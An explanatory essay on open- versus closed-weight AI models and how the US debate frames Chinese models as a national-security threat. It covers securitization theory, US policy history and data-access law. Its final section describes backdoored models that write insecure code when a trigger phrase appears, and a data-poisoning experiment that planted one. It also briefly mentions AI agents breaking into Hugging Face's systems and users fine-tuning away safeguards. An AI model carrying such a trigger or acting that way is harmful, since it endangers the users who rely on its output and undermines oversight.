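# Open and closed AI models and the national-security framing of China

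## What are open and closed models, and what is a security framing?

A company that builds a powerful AI model can publish it for anyone to download, or keep it on its own computers and sell access. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which is wiser. In the United States much of that disagreement concerns China, whose companies make most of the strongest downloadable models. Some people argue that these models endanger national security, and others argue that restricting them would let a rival dominate the field. Judging either argument requires knowing what a person who downloads a model gets, and how a policy question changes when people discuss it as a matter of national security.

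### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. After training, they determine how the model responds to what a user types. Training is expensive, but anyone who has the finished weights can use the model without training it themselves.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. The most capable models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed.

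Many people call open-weight models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of the training data that the official definition of open-source AI requires. Users can therefore run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. Licences also differ. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, limited some of its 2024 Qwen models to research, then released the 2025 generation on terms that allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

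Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because people copy the files and pass them on, and the developer cannot recall them. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and can remove the developer's safeguards this way. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users sometimes weaken those safeguards by accident. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model.

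### App, service or download

"Using a Chinese model" can mean several different things, and the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro by the Chinese startup Moonshot AI in late October 2026 illustrates them one after another. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that, for the first week and a half, people could reach the model only through Moonshot's own applications or its API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's computers. With the app, Moonshot runs everything, including the program on the user's phone. A business that calls the API builds its own product around the model but still sends Moonshot every request, including any customer data in it.

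In early November, Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. This made the model available for independent deployment, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A bank or university could then self-host it, meaning run it on its own or rented servers, without sending any data to Moonshot. Until its weights are released, an "open" model is in practice closed. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) made this point in July about the previous Kimi model, which developers could not yet inspect, modify or run themselves.

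Users can also buy access to the model from other companies, which download the weights and run it on their own machines. Databricks, an American data company, is one of more than a dozen firms that offer Kimi K3.1 Pro this way. Its customers use Chinese weights but send their data to an American business.

Self-hosting a model stops data from flowing to its developer, but it does not change what training has put into the weights. A model that avoids certain subjects or tends to write insecure code will still do so on the user's own server, unless someone trains it not to.

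Not everyone who may download a model can run it. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Either size is far more than a home computer can handle. Many smaller open-weight models run on a laptop, and some on a phone.

Distillation makes the distinction between open and closed models less clear. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model on them, so that the second model picks up some of the first one's abilities. This requires only the strong model's outputs, so keeping its weights secret does not prevent it. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling somebody else's model without permission is disputed. *US Leadership on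 Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the leading closed laboratories sell American developers of open-weight models the right to distil their models.

### Who makes open-weight models, and who uses them

Chinese companies lead in large open-weight models. In November 2026 the seven highest-scoring models in *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, came from seven Chinese developers: Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, InclusionAI, Xiaomi and Alibaba. The order depends somewhat on the measure used. On another of the firm's indices, in its general comparison of open-weight models (*开放权重模型比较*), the American company Thinking Machines came fourth and the French company Mistral seventh. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

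Use of the Chinese models is harder to measure because researchers can't see what happens on private servers. Instead, they use downloads, derivative models and traffic through intermediaries as indirect measures.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most careful count of downloads, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Between November 2023 and March 2026, it counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones, with China taking the lead in the summer of 2025. The report counts any request to the server that holds a model's files as a download, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model raise the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (Kimi has 2.8 trillion) account for about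 three quarters of the total, so the count is weak evidence of who uses the most powerful systems.

Larger download figures need to be read with care. In August 2026, Rai reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) that Alibaba's models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, or about 500 million times a month. Lambert and Brand had counted 154 million downloads for Qwen in February. It seems more likely that the two totals cover different sets of models than that downloads more than tripled almost at once, since Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and other systems that do not write text. China's industry ministry puts downloads of all Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. People's Daily Online, the party newspaper's site, repeated that figure in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*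 (2026) without saying what time period it covers or which platforms it includes.

Download shares also depend on which downloads are counted in the total. Meinhardt and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers 15.8%. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% for roughly the year to March 2026. Growth explains part of the difference, but the totals may also differ. About half of all downloads go to models by individuals or groups with no clear home country, and it is uncertain whether the 41% is a share of all downloads or only of downloads of models with a known origin.

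Derivative models are better evidence of what developers build on. A derivative is a published model made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. By Lambert and Brand's count, 70% of the new derivatives that appeared in February 2026 had a Chinese base model. Constellation Research, citing Hugging Face's August 2026 figures, reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. In South Korea, an American ally, accounts published 1,845 models between January and August 2026, of which 49.3% had a Chinese base and 35.9% an American one, according to a Korean think tank's study that Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* for China's state-run Global Times. Most of the very large open models that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were also adaptations of Chinese ones, as the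 Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 noted in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Many of these adaptations, however, are just conversions that let a Chinese model run on a particular American chip. And 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so a large number of derivatives does not imply a large number of users.

The third measure is traffic, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. Chu (2026) reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, also for the Global Times, that OpenRouter handled 172 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11, 2026, of which 86.74 trillion went to Chinese models and 18.97 trillion to American ones. By mid-November the weekly Chinese figure had reached 119.1 trillion. These figures cover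 only traffic through OpenRouter, so they exclude direct use of ChatGPT or Claude and use of self-hosted models.

Together, the three measures leave little doubt that people who build on open weights now usually start with a Chinese model. They do not show how many hospitals, banks or ministries depend on one, which anyone making a security argument would need to know.

### Framing and securitization

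To frame an issue is to present it in a way that highlights some facts, causes and remedies over others. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong model. A university scientist may describe the release as a free research tool, which suggests downloading it. An American competitor may call it dumping, the sale of goods below cost to drive out rivals, which suggests a remedy in trade law. A defence official may describe it as a rival state's bid for influence over other countries' infrastructure, which suggests bans and controls. All three may have their facts right, but they highlight different facts, and this strongly influences which remedy seems appropriate.

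The last of these is a security framing, and political scientists have a theory of how such framings succeed. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call it securitization, the process by which people present a matter, and others accept it, as an existential threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. First, an actor declares that something's survival is threatened. The actor is typically someone with the standing to be believed, such as a minister or a general. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can be an economy, a culture or the climate. An audience, such as a parliament or the voters, then has to accept the claim. Until it does, the claim is only a "securitizing move", and many such moves fail. If the audience agrees, the actor gains room for exceptional measures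 that it would otherwise have had to argue for at length, such as secrecy, emergency powers, bans without the usual hearings and spending without the usual scrutiny.

In the dispute over open-weight models, the actor might be a senator, an agency head, or the chief executive of a company that sells closed models and would profit from a ban. The referent object might be the country's military lead or its power grid. The theory fits measures less well, because much of what governments do in the name of security, such as requiring export licences, is routine administration under laws that have existed for decades. Securitization is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, judged by how much the appeal to security displaces the ordinary process of evidence, objection and review.

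Securitization theory describes how a claim wins acceptance, not whether it is true, so calling an issue "securitized" does not mean the threat is exaggerated. In October 1962 President Kennedy told Americans that Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened them, and he ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. This met every part of the definition of securitization, and the missiles were real. Forty years later the American and British governments declared Iraq's weapons of mass destruction a grave threat, won the votes they needed and went to war, but inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles. The political process was much the same in both cases, and only evidence about the weapons could show which claim was true. The same applies to claims about AI models. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can contest the evidence,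 but they did not hold that every alarm is false.

### Telling whether a frame shapes a debate

The simplest check is the substitution test, which puts another country's name into an argument to see whether the conclusion still follows. For example, a minister might say, "Our hospitals must not use this Chinese chatbot, because Chinese law can force its maker to hand over patients' data." The test replaces China with an ally whose law gives its own agencies a similar power. If the minister would still object, the argument is about data and legal compulsion, and the word "Chinese" adds nothing. If the minister would not object, he or she needs to give a further reason. There may well be a good one, such as that one government has a record of stealing medical data and the other has none. An argument that fails the test is therefore incomplete but not necessarily wrong, and the test shows which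 premise still needs evidence.

A survey experiment can measure how wording affects support for a policy. Researchers randomly divide respondents into groups and describe the same policy to each, changing only the wording, perhaps from "a foreign company" to "a Chinese company". Because the groups are random, any difference in support beyond sampling error comes from the wording. The reason for the difference is less certain, because respondents who read "Chinese" may be reacting to the label or making a sensible inference about laws and intentions that the other version gave them no reason to make. These experiments also usually survey the public rather than the officials who write the rules.

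For officials, the check is whether their decisions follow the evidence of danger or the country label. If danger drives policy, two models that do equally badly in safety tests should face similar restrictions wherever they come from, and governments should tighten or relax the rules as new results come in. If the label drives policy, governments will treat models with similar results differently, or restrict a model before anyone has tested it. This check comes closest to what matters, but it is also the hardest to carry out, because there are few decisions to compare, each has several causes, and outsiders cannot rule out that a government is acting on intelligence it cannot publish. Even so, a government that relies on secret evidence is asking its audience to accept the threat on trust, which is the situation securitization theory describes.

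## How did China enter the argument on both sides?

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In July 2025 the White House published a plan for a race to "global dominance" in AI. Over those eight years, Americans on both sides of the debate over whether AI companies should publish their models' weights came to argue from the same premise, that the United States must stay ahead of China.

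### The 2017 plan

China's State Council aimed for Chinese AI to match the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, when the core industry should be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion at the time (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote that developed countries were already pursuing it to protect their own security. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in fields from basic theory to high-end chips.

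In one of the plan's four basic principles, headed "Open-Source and Open", the State Council endorsed open-source sharing and told civilian and military researchers to exchange their results, which it called civil-military integration. In 2017 this concerned software and research platforms, since nobody was yet publishing large language models. But both sides of the later American argument can cite the principle. Those worried about the Chinese army can use it as evidence that civilian AI will reach the military, and those worried about competition can use it as evidence that China regarded sharing as a way to catch up.

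The translators of China's AI plan disagreed about how alarming it was. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus, with little on how to achieve its goals beyond spending money. He thought it was wrong to treat the plan merely as a bid for world domination, because the planners were mostly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. His co-author Elsa Kania gave more weight to the military passages and thought China might overtake the United States.

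Washington focused on the 2030 goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing an AI race began with this plan, and describes how quickly companies used those fears. (Transformer is an AI news publication whose main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, and the article openly criticizes the race story.) In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. This argument against regulation in general became an argument about weights only in 2023, when Meta released Llama, the first family of strong American language models that large numbers of outsiders could run themselves.

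### The telecommunications agency weighs both cases

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, took on the study. It asked for public comments and received 332.

Meta made the simplest case for open models in its comment, warning that if the United States restricted sharing, models from other countries might "become the global norm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Limits on Sharing AI Technology May Dim US Influence* (2024). Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said, "It's not as if that vacuum is not going to be filled by others."

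NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, set out the opposing case in more detail. Many American open-weight models were then better than most closed models made abroad, so a Chinese developer could use one instead of paying to train its own, and spend the savings on products or staff. It could also study how the Americans had designed and trained the model. An army could run the model on its own computers, where the American developer couldn't see how it was used. Publishing the weights would also undercut Washington's controls on sales of advanced chips to China. Those controls work by denying Chinese laboratories computing power, but most of that power is needed for training, which a downloaded model has already undergone.

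NTIA also found geopolitical benefits in open-weight models. Foreign governments and companies that can use an American one may not build their own, and poorer countries with access to one may rely less on models from U.S. rivals. Wide use would give the United States more influence over how other countries govern AI. But the agency added that people who build on American weights may not respect democratic values.

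NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not impose restrictions "at this time", but collect evidence, including on how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed ones, and be ready to act. Throughout, NTIA considered marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology already pose. It said it was unknown how much open weights added to foreign military research.

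NTIA made two observations that weaken the case for closing models. OpenAI had told the agency that it could detect and cut off hackers linked to hostile states because ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's own computers. NTIA pointed out that these hackers had evidently been using a closed model even though open ones existed. It also noted that the danger would remain whatever Washington did if other countries published comparable weights, which was still mostly hypothetical in 2024.

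### "Let China take the lead": the California bill

While NTIA was working, California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The bill did not ban open weights, but a duty of care is harder to meet when any user can remove a model's safeguards, as with open weights. Masao Dahlgren of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted SB 1047 among the proposals to limit open models (Dahlgren, 2024, in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*).

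Opponents of the bill made China part of their campaign. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That would happen only if the bill raised costs or legal risks enough that American developers released fewer or weaker models, and if Chinese developers were good enough to replace them. Neither condition was absurd in 2024, but the slogan left both out, so readers couldn't check them.

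Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His stated objection was that it regulated models based on size and cost instead of how risky their use was, so the veto is poor evidence that the China argument succeeded.

Dahlgren complained that people on all sides were arguing about regulation "in national security language" without consulting those who buy technology for the armed forces. He argued for open models based on the Pentagon's needs. It could run them inside its own networks, draw on more suppliers, and hire a second contractor to maintain a system when the first proved expensive, much as the Army now demands the technical data for its helicopters. These benefits would exist even if China had no AI industry. He thought the value of export controls on weights depended on which analogy was right. Controls make sense if weights are like nuclear weapons, but they would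 mainly hold back something useful if weights are like the encryption methods that governments restricted in the Cold War and that now protect online banking.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known example in the case for closing models dates from November 1, 2024, when Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had used Llama to build a military tool called ChatBIT. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions about operational decisions. They hoped to extend it later to strategic planning and command.

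ChatBIT's performance is much less clear than the headlines suggested. Reuters repeated the researchers' claim that it outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, identifies the comparison model as Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had also made from Llama. ChatBIT beat it on two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE, which score an answer largely by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text. A model fine-tuned on military writing would probably score higher on these measures whether or not officers found it useful. Reuters could not establish whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

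The accounts also differ on which Llama it was. Reuters says Llama 2, but gives the release date as February 2023, when the original Llama came out. Cheung's description fits the original better too. If it was the original, the example is slightly awkward for both sides, because Meta had offered that version only to researchers who applied, and somebody leaked the weights within days.

ChatBIT was one of several such cases. Cheung describes engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a large state arms maker, who used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In one simulation, this raised the score for their jamming strategy by 25 to 31 percent. Police researchers in Zhejiang province studied using Llama to sort reports and predict incidents. Meta's licence prohibited military use and espionage, but Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers", and Meta probably could not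 have enforced them against a foreign army.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, who led much of Meta's AI research, doubted that the Chinese team had achieved much with so little data. The company then made its own argument about China in a statement quoted by Meyer (2024) in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*. It said the role of one outdated American model was "irrelevant" because China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones.

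Three days after the Reuters story, Meta allowed American agencies and contractors working on national security, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, to use Llama. The contractors could now do, with Meta's permission, roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without it. Clegg's (2024) *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* presented the decision as a contribution to America's position in "the global race for AI leadership". Meyer doubted that the announcement was a response to Reuters, since partnerships on that scale take longer than a weekend to arrange.

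Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, instead said the case showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill to extend export controls to AI models, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". Within the week, Just Security's essay *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* objected that the bill could in effect stop American developers from publishing weights at all. It argued that China already had models that equalled or beat American ones, so its use of an early Llama was no threat, and that what mattered was whether other countries would rely on American or Chinese AI.

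The Llama papers are good evidence that military researchers will use whatever models are available and that licence terms do not stop them. They give little support to the claim that publishing Llama gave China a military advantage, because nobody has shown what the researchers would have lacked without it. They might have lacked a good deal in early 2023, but by late 2024 they could have started from Alibaba's Qwen.

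### DeepSeek R1 turns the fear around

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's best such model on sale at the time, on tests of mathematics and programming. Its licence allowed almost any use. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether strong AI needed as many expensive chips as they had assumed.

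Until then the security argument had mostly concerned American models going to China. In its risk analysis, NTIA had assumed that American open-weight models were among the best available and that rivals would want them. R1 was a Chinese model that Americans wanted to use, and people began to worry that American companies would build products on a model that might repeat Chinese government positions, contain hidden faults, or leave them dependent on a supplier in Hangzhou.

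This new fear calls for different remedies. An export rule can stop an American company from publishing weights, but it can't stop an American from downloading Chinese ones. To address that, a government has to restrict domestic use, test the models and warn people about them, or ensure that there are American models developers prefer. R1 also changed the older argument. Closing American models denied China less once Chinese companies could make comparable ones, and the idea that developers might switch to Chinese models was no longer just speculation.

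Perceptions of Chinese models changed faster than their use. Chinese companies had been publishing capable models since 2023, but politicians who had never heard of Qwen now knew about DeepSeek. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face did not overtake those of American models until the summer of 2025.

Some used R1 to argue for deregulation. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day of R1's release. Transformer reports that David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said R1 showed Trump was right because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies". That claim is doubtful for open weights, at least. The order required developers of the largest models to report on them to the government, but the study it commissioned advised against restricting publication.

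### What the Action Plan says

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, after a public consultation in which OpenAI and others urged it to beat China. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with the race for global dominance. In the full text, *2025 AI Action Plan*, the section on open models begins instead with three practical benefits: startups can use these models without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send to a closed developer, and academic researchers can access the weights, which they often need for rigorous experiments.

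The administration makes the strategic argument in three sentences. "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values," it writes. Open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research", and so have "geostrategic value". The passage does not explain how setting a standard brings power, or which values are meant. A later section on exports comes closer to an explanation. There the White House warns that countries unable to get American AI will turn to America's rivals, and argues that spreading American technology will stop those rivals from making allies dependent on theirs. A country whose hospitals and ministries run on foreign technology has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier, and the administration wants that supplier to be the United States.

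The policy that follows is fairly mild. Whether to publish a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government should provide a supportive environment. The White House recommended five actions:

- develop a financial market in computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without long contracts
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme of the National Science Foundation
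- make that programme permanent enough to serve more researchers
- publish a new national strategy for AI research
- have NTIA bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

None of these restricts weights or is aimed specifically at China. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open-sourcing unexpected, because some administration members worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

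Elsewhere in the plan, the White House named China and told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to examine Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI was also to assess how widely Americans had adopted foreign AI systems, and to check adversaries' systems used in the American economy for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to make a system misbehave. R1 had raised these same concerns.

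The White House plan also reflects the older fear. It calls for tighter enforcement of chip controls and promises to prevent adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Yet anyone who downloads an American open-weight model benefits from American investment for free, and the plan's section on open models does not address this. In practice, the administration chose to withhold chips from China while letting companies give away models. That is defensible if chips are the scarcer resource, but the plan gives no argument for it.

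### The two arguments written out

The case for closing runs as follows:

1. The United States must stay ahead of China in AI.
2. Publishing the weights of a strong American model gives Chinese companies and armed forces abilities that they could not otherwise get as soon or as cheaply.
3. This costs the United States more than it gains from having other people build on its models.
4. Therefore the United States should restrict the publication of strong models.

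The case for opening starts in the same place:

1. The United States must stay ahead of China in AI.
2. If American companies stop publishing weights, many developers around the world will build on Chinese models instead.
3. The country whose models others build on gains lasting influence and business.
4. Withholding American weights would deny China little, because its own developers can make comparable models.
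5. Therefore the United States should encourage American companies to publish.

Zuckerberg was still making the second argument in August 2026, when he told Fortune (2026) that the goal should be for American open models "to be the best globally".

Both sides share the first premise but mean somewhat different things by it. Those who favour closing usually measure the lead by what each country's best models can do, while those who favour opening usually measure it by how many people use them. The third premise of the case for opening is also less secure than its defenders suppose. American businesses can switch between open-weight models fairly easily, so influence gained from popularity this year may not last.

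The two sides' factual disagreement is about how good Chinese models would be if American companies published nothing. If they would be much worse, closing would deny China something valuable and leave developers elsewhere without a good Chinese alternative. If they would be about as good, closing would deny China little and cede the market to it.

In 2024 informed people could hold either view. By November 2026, when Chinese companies made all seven of the top-ranked large open-weight models, it was hard to argue that China needed American open weights of ordinary strength. The case for keeping weights closed is stronger for the few American models that are still months ahead of any Chinese model. Their developers already keep them closed, though rivals can still distil them. Just Security's essay noted that Alibaba's Qwen sometimes told users it was Claude, Anthropic's closed model, and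 took this as a sign of distillation.

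## Which arguments depend on who made the model?

People who distrust Chinese AI models tend to give several reasons at once. They say that the models pass users' data to Beijing, contain hidden faults, make customers dependent, give anyone dangerous abilities, rest on stolen work and strengthen a dictatorship. Only some of these six arguments depend on the models being Chinese, and replacing China with another country in each one shows which.

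Three countries make useful substitutes for China. France is a democracy and an American ally, and its company Mistral publishes open-weight models. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the open-weight Falcon models. Hereditary rulers govern the UAE, which has no political parties but is a close American partner. The United States is useful because many users of American models live in other countries, and they can ask the same questions about an American supplier that Americans ask about a Chinese one.

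### "Authoritarian" and "strategic rival"

People often call China "authoritarian" and a "strategic rival" as if the two terms meant the same thing. A government is authoritarian if voters cannot remove it and courts, legislators and journalists cannot restrain it. A strategic rival is a state that competes with another for military or economic power, whatever its system of government. The UAE is authoritarian but not a rival of the United States. Japan in the 1980s was a democracy and a US ally, but competition from its chipmakers alarmed Washington.

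The labels "authoritarian" and "rival" support different inferences. Little stops an authoritarian government from turning a company against its customers, and a rival government has a motive to do so when those customers are American. Most security arguments need both the power and the motive, and a speaker who has shown one can easily assume the other.

### Data that reaches the Chinese state

The argument about data holds only if a user's material reaches a Chinese company, the Chinese state can make the company hand it over, and the state would use it to harm the user or the user's country. When someone uses the company's app or API, the material does reach the company. A startup that builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's API, for example, continually sends pieces of its code to China. A single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words, as Fedasiuk notes in *China's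 AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026).

The developer of a self-hosted model ordinarily receives no data from its use. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* describes how Hugging Face responded when agents powered by OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked it. It then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai on its own systems, which kept the sensitive data in-house. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Semafor that the safety question is who owns and operates the server, regardless of who made the model.

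The data argument is therefore weakest against open-weight models. It applies fully to closed models, because their customers must send data to the developer.

### What China's intelligence law requires

For data that does reach a Chinese company, critics usually cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand such help, and under Article 10 they work both in China and abroad. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution under Article 28. According to WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, the earlier Counterespionage Law mainly required organizations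 to prevent spying against China, whereas the 2017 law requires them to help with China's own intelligence work.

The law also sets limits. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights, Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers, and Article 27 lets anyone complain to "relevant authorities" that it does not name. The telecommunications company Huawei, relying on a narrow reading of Chinese law, said that the state had no authority to make firms install backdoors and had never asked Huawei for intelligence help. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) contrasts this denial with the wording of Article 7. The Financial Times reported that Huawei also commissioned a 37-page opinion from a Chinese law firm. A Chinese vice-minister said that Beijing asks companies to obey local law abroad.

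These assurances mean little unless somebody can hold the agencies to the limits. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, calls China's courts "an arm of the state" in Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. Robert Williams of Yale Law School argues in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* (2020) that a Chinese company could hardly do in a national-security case what Apple did in 2016, when it openly refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone and contested the order in court.

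If Clarke and Williams are right, the 2017 law matters less than its fame suggests, because officials could pressure companies before it existed and could still do so if the legislature repealed it. The duty of secrecy would also require a company that had received a demand to deny it. A writer for The Cipher Brief, a security news site, points out that outsiders therefore can't tell which companies the state has called on.

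This does not mean that the Chinese government reads all the data Chinese companies hold. Williams thinks American politicians have overstated the party's control of companies, and he cites Sacks's warning not to assume that the government has unlimited live access to their data. Sacks still thought that "if the Chinese government wants something, they can get it." Fedasiuk goes further than this evidence when he describes users as depositing their documents in a database open to the Chinese government.

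### The reply that American law compels companies too

Other governments make the same argument about the United States. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, describes a growing demand for what he calls immunity from foreign jurisdiction, meaning that a supplier must be beyond the reach of any foreign government's orders. France's cybersecurity agency requires this of sensitive cloud services. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24% of the provider, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold at most 39%. Google and Microsoft can take part only by licensing their technology to French companies. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that American surveillance law did not protect Europeans' data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's.

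France has already run the substitution test with the United States in China's place, and it reached much the same conclusion about the United States that Washington reaches about China.

The American reply is that forcing companies to hand over data under law differs from doing so without it. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), Cory told Congress's advisory commission on China that American companies face warrants and court orders that independent judges can review, publish figures on the demands they receive, and operate under scrutiny from elected officials and the press. In China, no independent court reviews the state's access to data, and no rule requires that access to be disclosed.

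This difference is real, but it benefits Americans more than foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, one of the laws at issue in the European case, let American agencies compel companies to help collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person. A special court approved the programme's rules every year, but not the individual targets. American courts therefore protect a French user less than Cory's list implies, though still more than Chinese courts protect any foreigner. American judges have ruled against the agencies, and some of those rulings are public.

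The argument about courts depends on regime type, so it would also apply to the UAE, whose judges are not independent of its rulers. It would not by itself justify treating a Chinese app more harshly than an Emirati one. Justifying that also requires the claim that Beijing has more reason than the UAE to use Americans' data against them, which is about rivalry rather than regime type. China's record of hacking supports this claim, but Cory concedes that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing deliberately uses its companies' overseas expansion to collect foreign data.

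Ownership also matters less than the legal debate suggests, because governments can spy through companies they don't own. Chander gives the example of a Twitter employee whom an American court convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Russian intelligence got into American government networks through SolarWinds, a Texas software company. For such reasons, Sacks proposed in Lawfare in 2020 that Washington regulate data access for all companies, regardless of national origin. She also warned that countries such as India could copy restrictions aimed at Chinese companies and use them against American ones.

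### Backdoors and slanted answers

A model with a backdoor might write sound code for years and then, when a prompt contains a certain phrase, write code with a security hole. The backdoor argument assumes that someone can plant a backdoor, that the buyer can't find it, and that the developer or its government wants to plant one.

Fedasiuk says the problem of planting and finding backdoors "is not about China, but about AI as a technology". He cites an experiment by Anthropic and the UK's AISI in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into a 13-billion-parameter model. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so the experiment is weak evidence about subtle sabotage. Still, anyone who can put text on the web could try this, and could poison a French or American model without its developer's knowledge.

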